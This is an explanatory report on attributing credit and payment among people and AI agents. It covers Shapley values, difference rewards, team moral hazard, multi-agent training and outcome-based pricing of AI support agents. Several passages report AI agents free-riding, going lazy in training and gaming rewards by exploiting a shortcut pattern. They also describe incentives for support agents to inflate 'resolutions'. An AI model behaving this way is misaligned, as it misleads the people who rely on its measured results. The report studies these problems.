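CoTrace does not measure what would have happened without the AI. If the AI suggests the rest stop, it gets the credit in the log, even if the traveller would have thought of it a minute later. Kim and colleagues checked a sample of the labels by hand and found them over 90% accurate, but that check compares two readings of the same conversation. In their simulations, the number of requirements created was unrelated to the quality of the result. They describe the scores as estimates, not measures of responsibility.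 Two teaching assistants who used CoTrace to review the same student's work identified similar patterns of AI use, but one gave the student 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100.

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares a person's workflow with a version without AI that a language model invents. The method records the person's screen and keystrokes and divides the work into n steps. GPT-5.2 then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have taken without it, which gives a longer workflow of m steps. The score is (m − n) ÷ m, the share of steps saved. If a reviewer takes 10 steps, two of them with AI, and each of those two would have taken five steps by hand, m is 18 and the score is 8 ÷ 18 = 44%.

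Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers who had either one hour or four hours for a programming task. People usually rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher for the developers with less time. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share of code written by the AI, the number of interactions with it and the developers' own ratings of their mental effort did not differ clearly between the groups. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of the invented steps as plausible.

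This is reasonable evidence that the score tracks reliance, but the score measures steps saved, not whether the outcome improved. It also treats all steps as equal and compares everyone with an average person. Some developers used AI for features they did not know how to build. For them, the invented workflow describes work they could not have done, so the score counts steps saved when, without the AI, there might have been no feature.

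### Degrees of responsibility

In a workflow with a safety check, the probability of necessity can miss the AI's contribution. On 20 of every 100 claims, the AI and the reviewer would each get the answer right alone, so neither is necessary. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure that covers such cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each supporter's degree is 1.

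For a claim that only the AI would get right, the AI's degree of responsibility is 1. For a claim that either the AI or the reviewer alone would get right, the outcome depends on one only if the other is removed, so each has a degree of 1/2. Unlike Shapley values, the degrees need not add up to 1. If a claim needs both the AI and the clerk, each has a degree of 1, whereas their Shapley values would each be 1/2.

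These measures depend on a model of what each participant would have done, and the insurer lacks that information. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) illustrates both the appeal of this approach and that weakness. It describes a system in which an AI decides a case when it is confident and otherwise flags it for a person. It defines an error as avoidable if a person working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if the person would have made the same mistake.

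| Error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The person who decided |

They applied this to chest X-rays and found 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones (83 that the AI had not flagged and 2 that it had). They could count these because a weak image-recognition model stood in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor. This let them run the "doctor" on every image, including those the AI had decided alone. To make the same count, a hospital would need a doctor to read every X-ray without the AI, which would eliminate the time the AI saves doctors.

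The scheme also assigns more than causal responsibility. The AI's failure to ask for help made a difference in 73 of the 158 errors (46%), but Qi and colleagues hold the AI and its designers responsible for 156 (99%). They include the 83 errors that the stand-in doctor would also have made because they think an AI should always consider whether to ask for help. They adopt this standard deliberately, arguing that existing measures, including those based on the Shapley value, tend to place too much blame on whoever contributes most. If a failure to ask were blameworthy only when asking would have helped, the AI and its designers would be responsible for 73 errors.

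## How paying for attributed contribution changes behaviour

The methods described so far measure a workflow in which nobody has much reason to care about the result. If the insurer pays its vendor for the AI's measured contribution, or gives its reviewers a bonus based on their share of the credit, the vendor or reviewers will put their effort into whatever the payment rewards. AI agents can also respond to how credit is divided, because developers train them by rewarding good results, and somebody has to decide how much of a team's reward each agent gets. A division of credit that seems fair after the work is done can therefore lead to worse work the next time.

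### Sharing out the whole output

Suppose three people form a partnership, and each chooses an amount of effort, e. The partnership's output, in money, is the sum of the three efforts. Effort costs the person who makes it e²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the last. The partnership does best if everyone raises their effort until a little more would cost as much as it produces, which happens at e = 1. The output is then 3, the effort costs 3 × ½ = 1.5, and the surplus is 1.5.

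If the partners split the output equally, someone who produces one more unit receives a third of it but bears the whole cost, so each partner stops at e = 1/3. Output falls to 1, the effort costs 3 × 1/18 = 0.17, and the surplus is 0.83. All three would be better off if everyone worked fully, but each would gain by working less while the others worked fully, which economists call free-riding. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. If one partner takes everything, that partner works fully, the others do nothing, and the surplus is 0.5.

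Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem does not come from a poor choice of shares. The term "moral hazard" refers to what people do when they don't bear the full consequences of their choices. The theorem applies to any team of two or more under these conditions:

- Nobody can see how hard each member works, only the total output.
- Each member cares only about their own pay minus the cost of their own effort.
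- The payments add up to exactly the output, whatever the output turns out to be.

Under these conditions, and some technical ones about how output and costs rise with effort, no payment rule makes it worthwhile for every member to work at the efficient level when the others do.

Fines for falling short don't solve the problem if the partners still share all the output. Border (2004) proves this in *Moral hazard in teams*, even for rules with sudden jumps in pay. Suppose the three partners' output is 2.9 instead of 3. Any one of them could have caused this by cutting their effort from 1 to 0.9, saving themselves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. Nobody knows who did it, so a rule that deters all three has to reduce each partner's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.285 in total. But output fell by only 0.1 and the partners still share all of it, so their total pay can fall by only 0.1.

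The partners can avoid this problem by agreeing to forfeit money. Under a rule like the one Border describes, each partner receives 0.9 if the output reaches 3 and nothing otherwise. If the others work fully, a partner who does the same keeps 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and one who slacks even slightly gets nothing. The rule has two weaknesses. If the others do nothing, no partner can profitably reach 3 alone, so a partnership in which nobody works is also stable. And if the partners narrowly miss the target, producing 2.9 for example, they have a strong incentive to abandon the agreement and share the output.

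An outside owner who keeps the money has no such reason. Holmstrom concluded that firms with an owner partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships, because the owner can run a payment scheme that does not balance. The insurer is in that position with its staff and vendor. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that when team members dislike risk, unbalanced schemes do not generally achieve full effort, but some balanced schemes can, such as a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one when output is low.

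The vendor of an AI assessor chooses how much to spend on testing it, updating it and running it for longer on difficult claims. If the vendor receives a third of what that spending adds to the joint outcome, it has a reason to spend too little, just as the partners have a reason to stop work early.

### Models that receive a share

Language models can also free-ride when given their own payoff to pursue. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested this with a game in which a model either answers an easy question and keeps 0.35 points, or pays a fee to look up a hidden danger that threatens only its partner. In one version, a scripted partner ensured that the team always succeeded and earned 1 point if the model looked up the danger, and always failed if it answered the question. Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share of the team's point.

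A self-interested model should look up the danger only if its share is greater than 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, it needs a share above 45%, although the look-up benefits the team at any share. Each model made 3,015 decisions. Across nine fees, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched at a share that differed from the predicted one by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 3.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

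Anthropic's Fable 5 looked up the danger in 98% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46%. Both could work out which option paid them more, and in some of their explanations they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the partner. But in the full game, without a scripted partner, Fable 5 looked up the danger 56% of the time when this was free and 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, and the team never succeeded at any fee. A company that gives its AI agents individual rewards should therefore test how they respond in the arrangement it plans to use.

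### Paying each party for the difference it makes

The owner could instead pay each partner the total output minus 2, the amount the other two produce when they work fully. A partner who produces one more unit is then paid one more unit, so each works at e = 1 and earns 1. If one partner cuts their effort by 0.1, all three lose 0.1 in pay. Total pay falls by 0.3 while output falls by only 0.1, and the owner keeps the 0.2 difference.

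A difference reward is a payment equal to the joint outcome minus the outcome of a fixed alternative without the rewarded party. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA around 2000 for systems with many learning agents. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life utility", after *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born.

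Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, express the argument for such payments in symbols. Let G(a) be the joint outcome when the parties take actions a, and let G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) be the outcome when some fixed action cᵢ replaces whatever party i did. The reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

The second term does not depend on i's action, so a change in that action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Party i can therefore raise its own pay only by raising the joint outcome.

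The argument fails if party i can influence the second term, for example if the AI leaves reviewers less able to work without it. The alternative also has to reset everything that i's action affects. Suppose the AI raises a doubt about a claim, which prompts the reviewer to ask for more evidence, and the evidence corrects the settlement. If the insurer calculates the outcome "without the AI" by deleting the AI's assessment but keeping the reviewer's request, the calculated settlement is still correct and the AI gets no credit for raising the doubt.

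Paying everybody the full joint outcome also aligns their interests with it, but they learn little from the payment about their own work. If a reviewer's bonus depends on the insurer's total number of correct claims, it will also change with hailstorms, software faults and colleagues' mistakes. Subtracting what the outcome would have been under the alternative removes much of this noise.

In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert simulated 100 agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel out. When every agent received the group's result as its reward, the agents had difficulty learning and did worse than a simple search that kept any random change that improved the result. The best results came from the "aristocrat utility", which rewards each agent with the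 group's result minus the average result over all the actions that agent could have taken. With 1,000 agents, its advantage over the search grew to as much as a factor of 20.

An agent often can't easily calculate what the outcome would have been if it had acted differently, because it seldom knows what all the others did. Colby and colleagues had each agent estimate this from its own past actions and the published joint outcomes. In tests with simulated agents, rewards based on these estimates achieved up to 98% of the performance of exact difference rewards.

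### Payments that do not add up

The insurer measures difference rewards against empty stages, so they equal the removal effects. The insurer therefore pays for 35 of the 50 correct claims that the workflow adds and keeps the value of the other 15. These rewards give the clerk, the vendor and the reviewer the right incentive to improve, but may be too small to make them stay.

When stages depend on each other, payments based on removal effects can add up to more than the total result. Suppose a workflow settles 100 claims correctly when the clerk and the AI both work, and none if either is missing. Each has a removal effect of 100 claims, so the insurer owes payment for 200 claims when only 100 were settled correctly.

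The insurer can correct both problems by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It could charge the clerk and the AI's vendor 50 each, leaving each with 50 when all goes well, or pay the reviewer a salary on top of a small difference reward. A fixed amount doesn't change what anyone gains from doing better work, but it shifts risk. If the clerk has a bad month and only 80 claims come out right, the vendor's payment falls from 50 to 30, although its AI worked as well as before. Few clerks would accept a contract that carried this kind of risk.

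### What Shapley pay rewards

Shapley payments always sum to the joint gain, so they avoid the adding-up problem. In the partnership, they also pay each partner exactly what that partner produces, which leads everyone to work fully. This is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, which covers only rules that depend on total output alone, because the Shapley value uses the output of every coalition. Difficulties arise when the stages interact.

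Suppose the vendor can improve its AI so that it gets four more claims per 100 right. The effect on its payment depends on which claims they are:

| The four additional claims | Gain to the insurer | Rise in the AI's difference reward | Rise in the AI's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need only the AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Need the AI and the clerk's corrections | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Need the AI, the clerk and the reviewer | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
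| The reviewer already gets them right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If a correct settlement is worth $100, teaching the AI to use the clerk's corrections is worth $400 to the insurer per 100 claims. If the work costs the vendor $300, the vendor will do it for a difference reward of $400 but not for a Shapley payment of $200. But under Shapley payments, the vendor will spend up to $200 on improving the AI on claims that the reviewer already settles correctly. This doesn't improve the insurer's result, and it takes $200 from the reviewer's share. The insurer might still want some duplication in case a reviewer is absent, but it should decide that for itself.

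*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training teams of AI agents on Shapley values. Yang, Mallick and colleagues write that this leaves "no credit inflation or free-riding" and argue that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit. The paper reports no experiments, but the claim is easy to check.

When two agents can each solve a task alone, the Shapley value splits the credit equally, so the duplicate earns as much as the original. Yang and colleagues are right that an agent gets zero if it can only copy, because it achieves nothing alone and adds nothing when the original is present.

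Credit is harder to assign correctly when an agent copies an answer it could have worked out itself. To find out what a coalition would achieve, Yang and colleagues replay the conversation up to the missing agent's first message and have the remaining agents write their messages again from there. When the agent it copied from is removed, the copier solves the task itself, so it receives half the credit for work it did not do. An agent trained on this signal has little reason to stop copying as long as it can still work alone.

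Free-riding of the kind Holmstrom described also persists under Shapley pay. If a result needs all four agents in a group, each receives a quarter of any improvement in it, as under equal sharing. Unlike equal sharing, Shapley pay gives no credit to an agent that contributes nothing to any coalition, but this advantage falls well short of ruling out free-riding.

### A creator who avoids better work by others

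Paying for contribution can also affect which method people choose. A programmer gets more of the credit for writing a worse replacement for a colleague's well-tested library than for using the library. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that this problem affects the Shapley value and a wide class of other credit rules.

Suppose a creator can produce a result in two ways. One version is the creator's own work and is worth 0.1. The other is worth 1 but consists entirely of a colleague's earlier work. If credit is based on the version the creator actually builds, the creator gets 0.1 for the first and nothing for the second. The creator therefore builds the first, and everyone else loses nine-tenths of the possible value. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number brings the loss arbitrarily close to the whole value.

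Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether a cleverer rule could prevent this by also considering the versions that the creator did not build. They assume that nobody's credit is negative and show that no rule can always steer the creator to the most valuable version and also have these three properties:

- Efficiency, which here means that the credits add up to the value of the version the creator built.
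- Nullity, a form of the null player axiom under which someone who would add nothing to any possible version gets nothing.
- Submodularity, a weaker form of additivity under which overlapping contributions earn no extra credit for being considered together.

The creator needs some credit for the good version to choose well. Nullity requires a rule based only on that version to give the creator no credit, so a rule that leads the creator to choose well must also depend on the other versions.

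Under efficiency and submodularity, the versions that the creator didn't build cannot change anyone's credit. Credit can be worked out separately for the built version and for the unbuilt ones. The unbuilt versions delivered nothing, so by efficiency the credits for them add up to zero, and since no credit is negative, each person's credit for them is zero. By submodularity, nobody's credit for all the versions together can then exceed their credit for the built version alone. Both sets of credits add up to the same total, so they must be equal for every person.

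Creators can still choose well under the theorem. If the good version also needed the creator's own work, the Shapley value would give the creator half its value, or 0.5, and the creator would build it. In the harmful example, the creator gets no credit for deciding to use the colleague's work, although a sensible manager might consider that decision a contribution. The insurer should worry most when a vendor can choose between using a clerk's corrected date and having its AI extract the date again from the raw form. If the vendor's payment depends on which stage supplied the date, extracting it again may pay better even when the AI makes more mistakes than the clerk.

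The condition to drop is submodularity, which means dropping additivity too, since additivity implies submodularity. Doron-Arad and Mossel give a simple rule that then works, dividing the value of whatever the creator builds equally among everyone who could have contributed to any version. The creator now gets 0.05 for the poor version and 0.5 for the good one, so they choose the good one. But the colleague would receive 0.05 for a poor version they had no part in, and equal division brings back the weak incentive to work that Holmstrom described. The three remaining conditions also allow more than one rule, so the parties have to negotiate which one to use.

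An owner who can afford an unbalanced budget can also give up efficiency. If the owner pays the creator the full value of what they build, minus a fixed sum, choosing the good version raises the creator's pay by 0.9.

### Training AI agents on a shared reward

Developers face the same choice when deciding how to reward AI agents that they train as a team by reinforcement learning. The agents attempt many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The simplest method is to give every agent the team's score.

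Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied how rewarding attributed contribution changes the behaviour of two agents that solve mathematics problems together. One agent plans and monitors the work while the other does the reasoning. Both use the same underlying model, with different instructions. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages and recorded how much the probabilities of the next message changed.

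Under an earlier training method that gave both agents the same reward, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. It often left its messages blank or repeated what the planner had written. The team's score on a standard set of 500 problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6%.

The result resembles free-riding, but Holmstrom's theorem does not explain it, because the two agents are one model with one reward and neither can gain at the other's expense. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training method, which divided the learning signal for each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. A turn in a two-turn conversation therefore had about twice the effect of a turn in an equally successful four-turn one. Conversations with a lazy agent were shorter,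 so the training unintentionally favoured them and in effect penalised effort.

Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added a reward for influence, averaged over similar messages from many attempts. They also rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and restarting when this helped. The score on the 500 problems rose to 78.6%. Averaged over seven sets of problems, the new method scored 58.4%, against 52.0% for the team trained on the shared reward alone and 55.1% for a single agent. Without the influence reward, the score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 45.3%, so that reward contributed much of the improvement. It is a rough substitute for contribution, because it measures how much a message changes the next one, not whether the change improves the answer.

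### Training on removal effects

*SHARP* is a training method that rewards contribution more directly. A planner assigns parts of a question to workers that search the web or run code. After each attempt, the method hides one worker's contribution and checks whether the final answer is still right. The worker's credit is 1 if hiding its contribution turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 if neither happens. The method's paper, *Who Deserves the Reward?*, describes this credit as Shapley-based, but it is a difference reward. Each agent's reward is 0.9 times the team's result plus 0.9 times its own credit, with a small addition for using its tools correctly.

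With the same 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four sets of questions, while the best rival, a team trained without individual credit, averaged 30.8%. On the set that supplied the training questions, SHARP scored 50.8% and the rival scored 47.0%, but the test had only 200 questions, so part of the gap could be luck. Crediting only the planner gave 47.6% and crediting only the workers gave 48.0%, so most of the gain came from crediting both.

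The credit changed the workers' behaviour only slightly. The share of workers whose contribution turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share that did harm fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than four-fifths of the workers still made no difference to the answer. Calculating the credit nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, although the trained team used about 9% less text per question.

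SHARP's alternative does not meet the condition for a fully aligned difference reward, because hiding a worker's contribution leaves in place any messages that other workers wrote in response to it. A worker may therefore get no credit for a discovery that a colleague has already repeated.

The planner's credit is proportional to the average credit of its workers, counting negative credits as zero. If the planner sends two workers to check the same fact and both get it right, removing either one changes nothing, so neither worker gets credit and the planner gets none for arranging a backup. A planner trained on this signal has a reason to assign each fact to a single worker, which saves effort but makes the team less reliable. The planner's reward gives equal weight to the team's result, which should limit the problem.

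### Credit for agents that work in sequence

In a workflow like the insurer's, an early stage affects the outcome partly by changing what later stages do. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the aristocrat utility to this case. An agent's credit is the expected team result after its action, minus the expected result just before it acted, given what the earlier agents had done. Later agents can respond to the action in this calculation, so the credit includes the agent's influence on them.

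Measuring these expectations directly would mean rerunning and rescoring the work many times. Deshmukh and colleagues instead fit a simple statistical model to the scores they already have, use the agents to generate alternative continuations, and use the statistical model to predict how those continuations would score.

COSAC was first tested on invented problems where the right credit was known. The measure was regret, the average shortfall from the best possible score over the course of training. With two agents, COSAC had a regret of 0.125, slightly worse than the 0.116 of a method that gives every agent the team's score. With ten agents, COSAC had the lower regret, 0.102 against 0.125. This fits Tumer and Wolpert's argument that a shared reward becomes noisier as the team grows, and it suggests that a team of three has little to gain from individual credit.

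The gain also depends on modelling how agents' choices interact. In a game where two agents succeed only if their choices match in a particular way, the shared reward gave a regret of 0.104. A model that added up each agent's effect did worse, at 0.144, while one that included the effects of pairs of choices did better, at 0.084. An insurer that pays its staff and vendor by a method that ignores how they interact could likewise do worse than one that pays everybody by the total.

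The results with language models are encouraging but limited. Deshmukh and colleagues trained teams of four small models on ten science questions, chosen because the agents initially disagreed about them. When the reward depended on all the agents agreeing on the right answer, COSAC's regret was 17% lower than the next-best method's. When it depended on each agent's own answer, the shared reward had a slightly higher final score than COSAC, 0.922 against 0.903.

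COSAC reduced regret by 61% compared with a shared reward in a programming team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer. The test covered ten tasks with three runs each, and one task accounted for 81% of the improvement in the average score. Without that task, the reduction was 24%, and COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and tied on one or two. The two methods reached the same final score in 22 of the 30 runs, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

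### When the outcome rewards a shortcut

Rewarding only the joint outcome can also teach agents to skip the work that was supposed to produce it. Malenfant used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score well, on the game with the hidden dangers. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of look-ups fell from 51% to 0.3%. The dangerous option in the original game always had the highest stated value, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the dangerous one.

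Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, prepares pairs of cases that look identical but hide different dangers, so the agent can't rely on visible clues instead of looking up the danger. It replays each case with and without the look-up and credits the agent only for the improvement the look-up causes, minus its cost. Across five models, the resulting instructions kept agents looking up the danger even after Malenfant changed the pattern. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the whole task almost every time, but the smaller open models often failed to act on a correct warning.

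## Gaming what counts as a success

Every payment for results needs a rule for which results are good. The insurer can have an auditor work out the right settlement, but most companies that buy AI by the result use a cheaper sign of success. The main example is customer support, where a vendor's AI agent answers the buyer's customers. Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays only for the queries the agent resolves. The vendor therefore earns more when more queries count as resolved, whether or not the customers' problems went away.

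Outcome-based pricing is spreading. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had given some major customers the option of paying only for tasks its AI completes, such as support conversations. OpenAI has not announced the option, and its prices, terms and customers are unknown, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. So outsiders can't tell what OpenAI counts as a completed task.

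### What the vendors count

The support vendors do publish their rules, which differ mainly in how they treat a customer who reads the AI's answer and never replies.

Intercom has renamed itself Fin, after its AI agent. Under Fin's terms, a conversation is resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped or doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours of Fin's last answer. If a customer leaves in frustration without asking for anything else, the conversation counts as an "assumed resolution" and the buyer pays. Fin doesn't charge if its last message was a question that the customer ignored.

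Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model judges that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request, the buyer pays for a "verified resolution". Otherwise, Zendesk records a "contained resolution" and doesn't charge for it.

*Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the fixed rules Salesforce uses to decide whether its Help Agent succeeded, as the company's product head for the service explained them to Martin. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also end without a handoff to a person, unless the last feedback is explicitly positive. Silence counts as success after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone.

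In the August version of HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* (2026), a conversation is resolved if the agent shared a source or carried out an action, such as a password reset, and the customer did not trigger a handoff to a person within 72 hours of their last message. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a vendor that agrees on the criteria with each buyer in advance and usually charges nothing for conversations that go to a person, but it gives no standard rule for customers who stop replying.

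| Vendor | Price per resolution | Silence before it counts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours | Fixed rules |
| Zendesk | About $1.20 to $2.00 | 72 hours | A language model that reads the conversation |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | 2 hours (chat), 10 minutes (phone) | Fixed rules |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours | Fixed rules |

The prices are not comparable because each is for something different. Salesforce (2026) has agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, so one company may soon own two of these rules.

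When a vendor charges per resolution, counting customers who go silent as successes can roughly double the bill. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović counted the outcomes of 29,003 conversations handled with software from the vendor Outlearn. The AI closed 45.9% of them without a human, staff took over 5.7%, and in the other 48.4% the customer left or stopped replying. If all of those silent customers counted as satisfied, the resolution rate would be 94.3%, and at $0.99 per resolution the buyers would owe about $27,100 instead of $13,200. Outlearn has a commercial reason to make its rivals' figures look inflated, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. The true rate is unknown, because some silent customers got what they needed and some of the conversations that the AI closed may have ended with a wrong answer.

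### Credited results and added results

Even an accurate count of resolved conversations can far exceed what the AI contributed. Suppose 1,000 customers open the support chat in a month, and the vendor bills the buyer for resolving 600 of those conversations at $0.99 each, or $594. The buyer keeps a holdout group of customers who get the help pages and a form for writing to staff, but not the AI. In that group, 450 of every 1,000 conversations close without a human agent, because the customer finds the answer on a help page or the late parcel turns up. The AI therefore adds 150 resolutions, and the buyer pays $594 ÷ 150 = $3.96 for each added resolution.

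Whether that is a good price depends on what human agents cost. If staff cost $6 per conversation, the AI saves the buyer $900 in staff costs for its $594 fee. If they cost $3, it saves $450 and the buyer loses $144. A buyer who multiplied the $3 by all 600 credited resolutions would expect to save $1,800.

The buyer could instead pay only for the added resolutions, at $3.96 each. The vendor would earn the same $594, but it would gain nothing from conversations that would have closed anyway. None of the four vendors in the table charges this way. The bill would also vary by chance. With 1,000 conversations in each group, the measured gain could fall anywhere from about 107 to 193 resolutions, so the invoice could range from about $420 to $760 for the same performance. A buyer with few conversations would have to settle the bill only once or twice a year.

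A holdout shows how many conversations would have closed without the AI, but not whether closing was good for the customer. If the buyer counts silence as success in both groups, an AI that wears people out until they leave will also appear to add resolutions.

### Taking the easy conversations

Suppose half of the 1,000 conversations are easy, such as questions about opening hours, and half are hard, such as disputed charges. The totals are the same as before:

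| | 500 easy conversations | 500 hard conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions billed | 450 | 150 |
| Would have closed anyway | 400 | 50 |
| Added by the AI | 50 | 100 |
| Bill | $445.50 | $148.50 |
| Cost per added resolution | $8.91 | $1.49 |

The hard conversations account for two-thirds of the benefit but only a quarter of the bill. An additional easy conversation earns the vendor 89 cents on average and adds 0.1 resolutions, while an additional hard one earns 30 cents and adds 0.2. The vendor therefore has a reason to attract simple questions, for instance by putting the chat window in front of the help page that would have answered them. This selective routing also distorts comparisons made from records.

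The evidence that vendors act on this incentive is commentary. Siena, a rival vendor that would like buyers to choose a different pricing model, argues that payment per resolution leads vendors to concentrate on queries their AI can finish alone and neglect those that need a person's help. But a vendor's costs also give it a reason to prefer easy queries. Fin set its price at $0.99 when it expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan, and a long, difficult conversation presumably costs more to run than a short one.

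Buyers can respond by controlling the routing. HubSpot lets them use channel, customer type or problem type to choose which conversations its agent handles. Craig Durr, the analyst who described the unpriced two-minute handoff, also recommends asking what share of the buyer's total volume the vendor will commit to handling. He told TechTarget that a vendor charging $2.00 and handling 70% of a buyer's queries is better than one charging $0.50 and handling 30%. That holds only if staff would otherwise have answered the additional queries.

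Billing against a holdout removes the incentive more directly, as long as the buyer measures easy and hard conversations separately. At $3.96 per added resolution, the vendor would earn an average of 40 cents for one more easy conversation and 79 cents for one more hard one, so it would earn more from the conversations where it adds more resolutions.

### Counting customers who gave up

A vendor can also raise its count by ending conversations sooner or by making it tedious to reach a person. Any rule that treats silence as success will count some people who gave up. Under Fin's rule, the buyer pays if the customer leaves after a poor answer, but not if the customer leaves after a sensible question. These terms create an incentive to avoid asking questions, but they aren't evidence that Fin's agent does so.

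Vendors sometimes describe their pricing more generously than their rules justify. Salesforce promises no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under its rules an unhappy customer who closes the chat after a few messages counts as resolved. Salesforce told Martin that it cannot know why a customer closed a tab. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Fin as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which leaves out assumed resolutions.

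The reported number of successes can differ widely from the buyer's own count. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, bosbeest (2025) reported that Fin had taken part in 40 conversations in four weeks and marked 16 as resolved. After reading them, bosbeest concluded that Fin had not solved nine of the 16, which lowers the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (7 of 40). This is one customer's judgement of a tiny sample, but staff had to answer people whom the system had already counted as helped.

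The same exchange became a dispute about billing. Intercom told buyers at an event in May 2025 that it would not charge for a resolution if a staff member replied after Fin. It then withdrew the statement as a mistake, and Fin's current terms still charge in that situation unless the customer asked for more help. bosbeest suspected that someone in management feared abuse. Under the withdrawn rule, a buyer could have cancelled every charge by having staff send a short follow-up message, so a definition the buyer controls is no safer than one the vendor controls.

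Wearing customers down also loses the vendor revenue. Gartner (2026) warns that people forced through several failed attempts with an AI before they reach a person are less likely to use it again, which leaves fewer conversations to bill. This is a weak deterrent when the customer has no other way to get help, as with a bank account or an insurance claim.

**Reopening windows.** A vendor can refund the buyer if the customer comes back. Fin does this even in a later billing period, but only if the customer returns to the same conversation. If they phone or start a new chat, the charge stands. HubSpot makes the result final after 72 hours. If a customer replies to an email thread on the fourth day, HubSpot reopens the conversation, and another answer from the agent can produce another charge. A stricter contract would cancel the charge if the same customer raised the same problem through any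 channel within, say, 30 days. If 60 of the 600 customers did so, the buyer would get back $59.40.

For some problems, the buyer can check evidence outside the conversation, such as whether the refund arrived or whether the customer logged in after the password reset. This evidence is harder to fake than a polite ending to a chat, but it takes longer to get. Zendesk's language model cannot supply this evidence because it reads only the text of the conversation.

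Since March 2026, Zendesk has listed the individual resolutions a buyer has used, so the buyer can audit a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of the 600 billed conversations and finds that the AI did not solve the problem in 30. The estimated failure rate is 15%, give or take about 5 percentage points. If the vendor refunds only those 30 charges, it keeps the money for roughly 60 similar failures among the unchecked conversations. The contract should therefore reduce the whole bill by 15%, or $89, so that the vendor gains nothing from false resolutions.

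Sampling also takes less time than arguing over every case. Siena quotes an operations manager who spent five hours a week disputing what counted as resolved. The reviewer should not work for the vendor because, as Durr notes, the company that chooses the proxy for success also sends the invoice.

### Passing the work to someone else

Most vendors charge nothing when a person has to finish the job, even if the AI did useful preparation. Intercom changed its pricing in March 2026. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that its agent often does most of the work on a subscription change or a disputed payment, then hands it to a person because the buyer's policies require approval. Fin now charges $0.99 when its agent completes a procedure that the buyer has set up to end in a handoff. It doesn't charge when the customer demands a person or the procedure fails.

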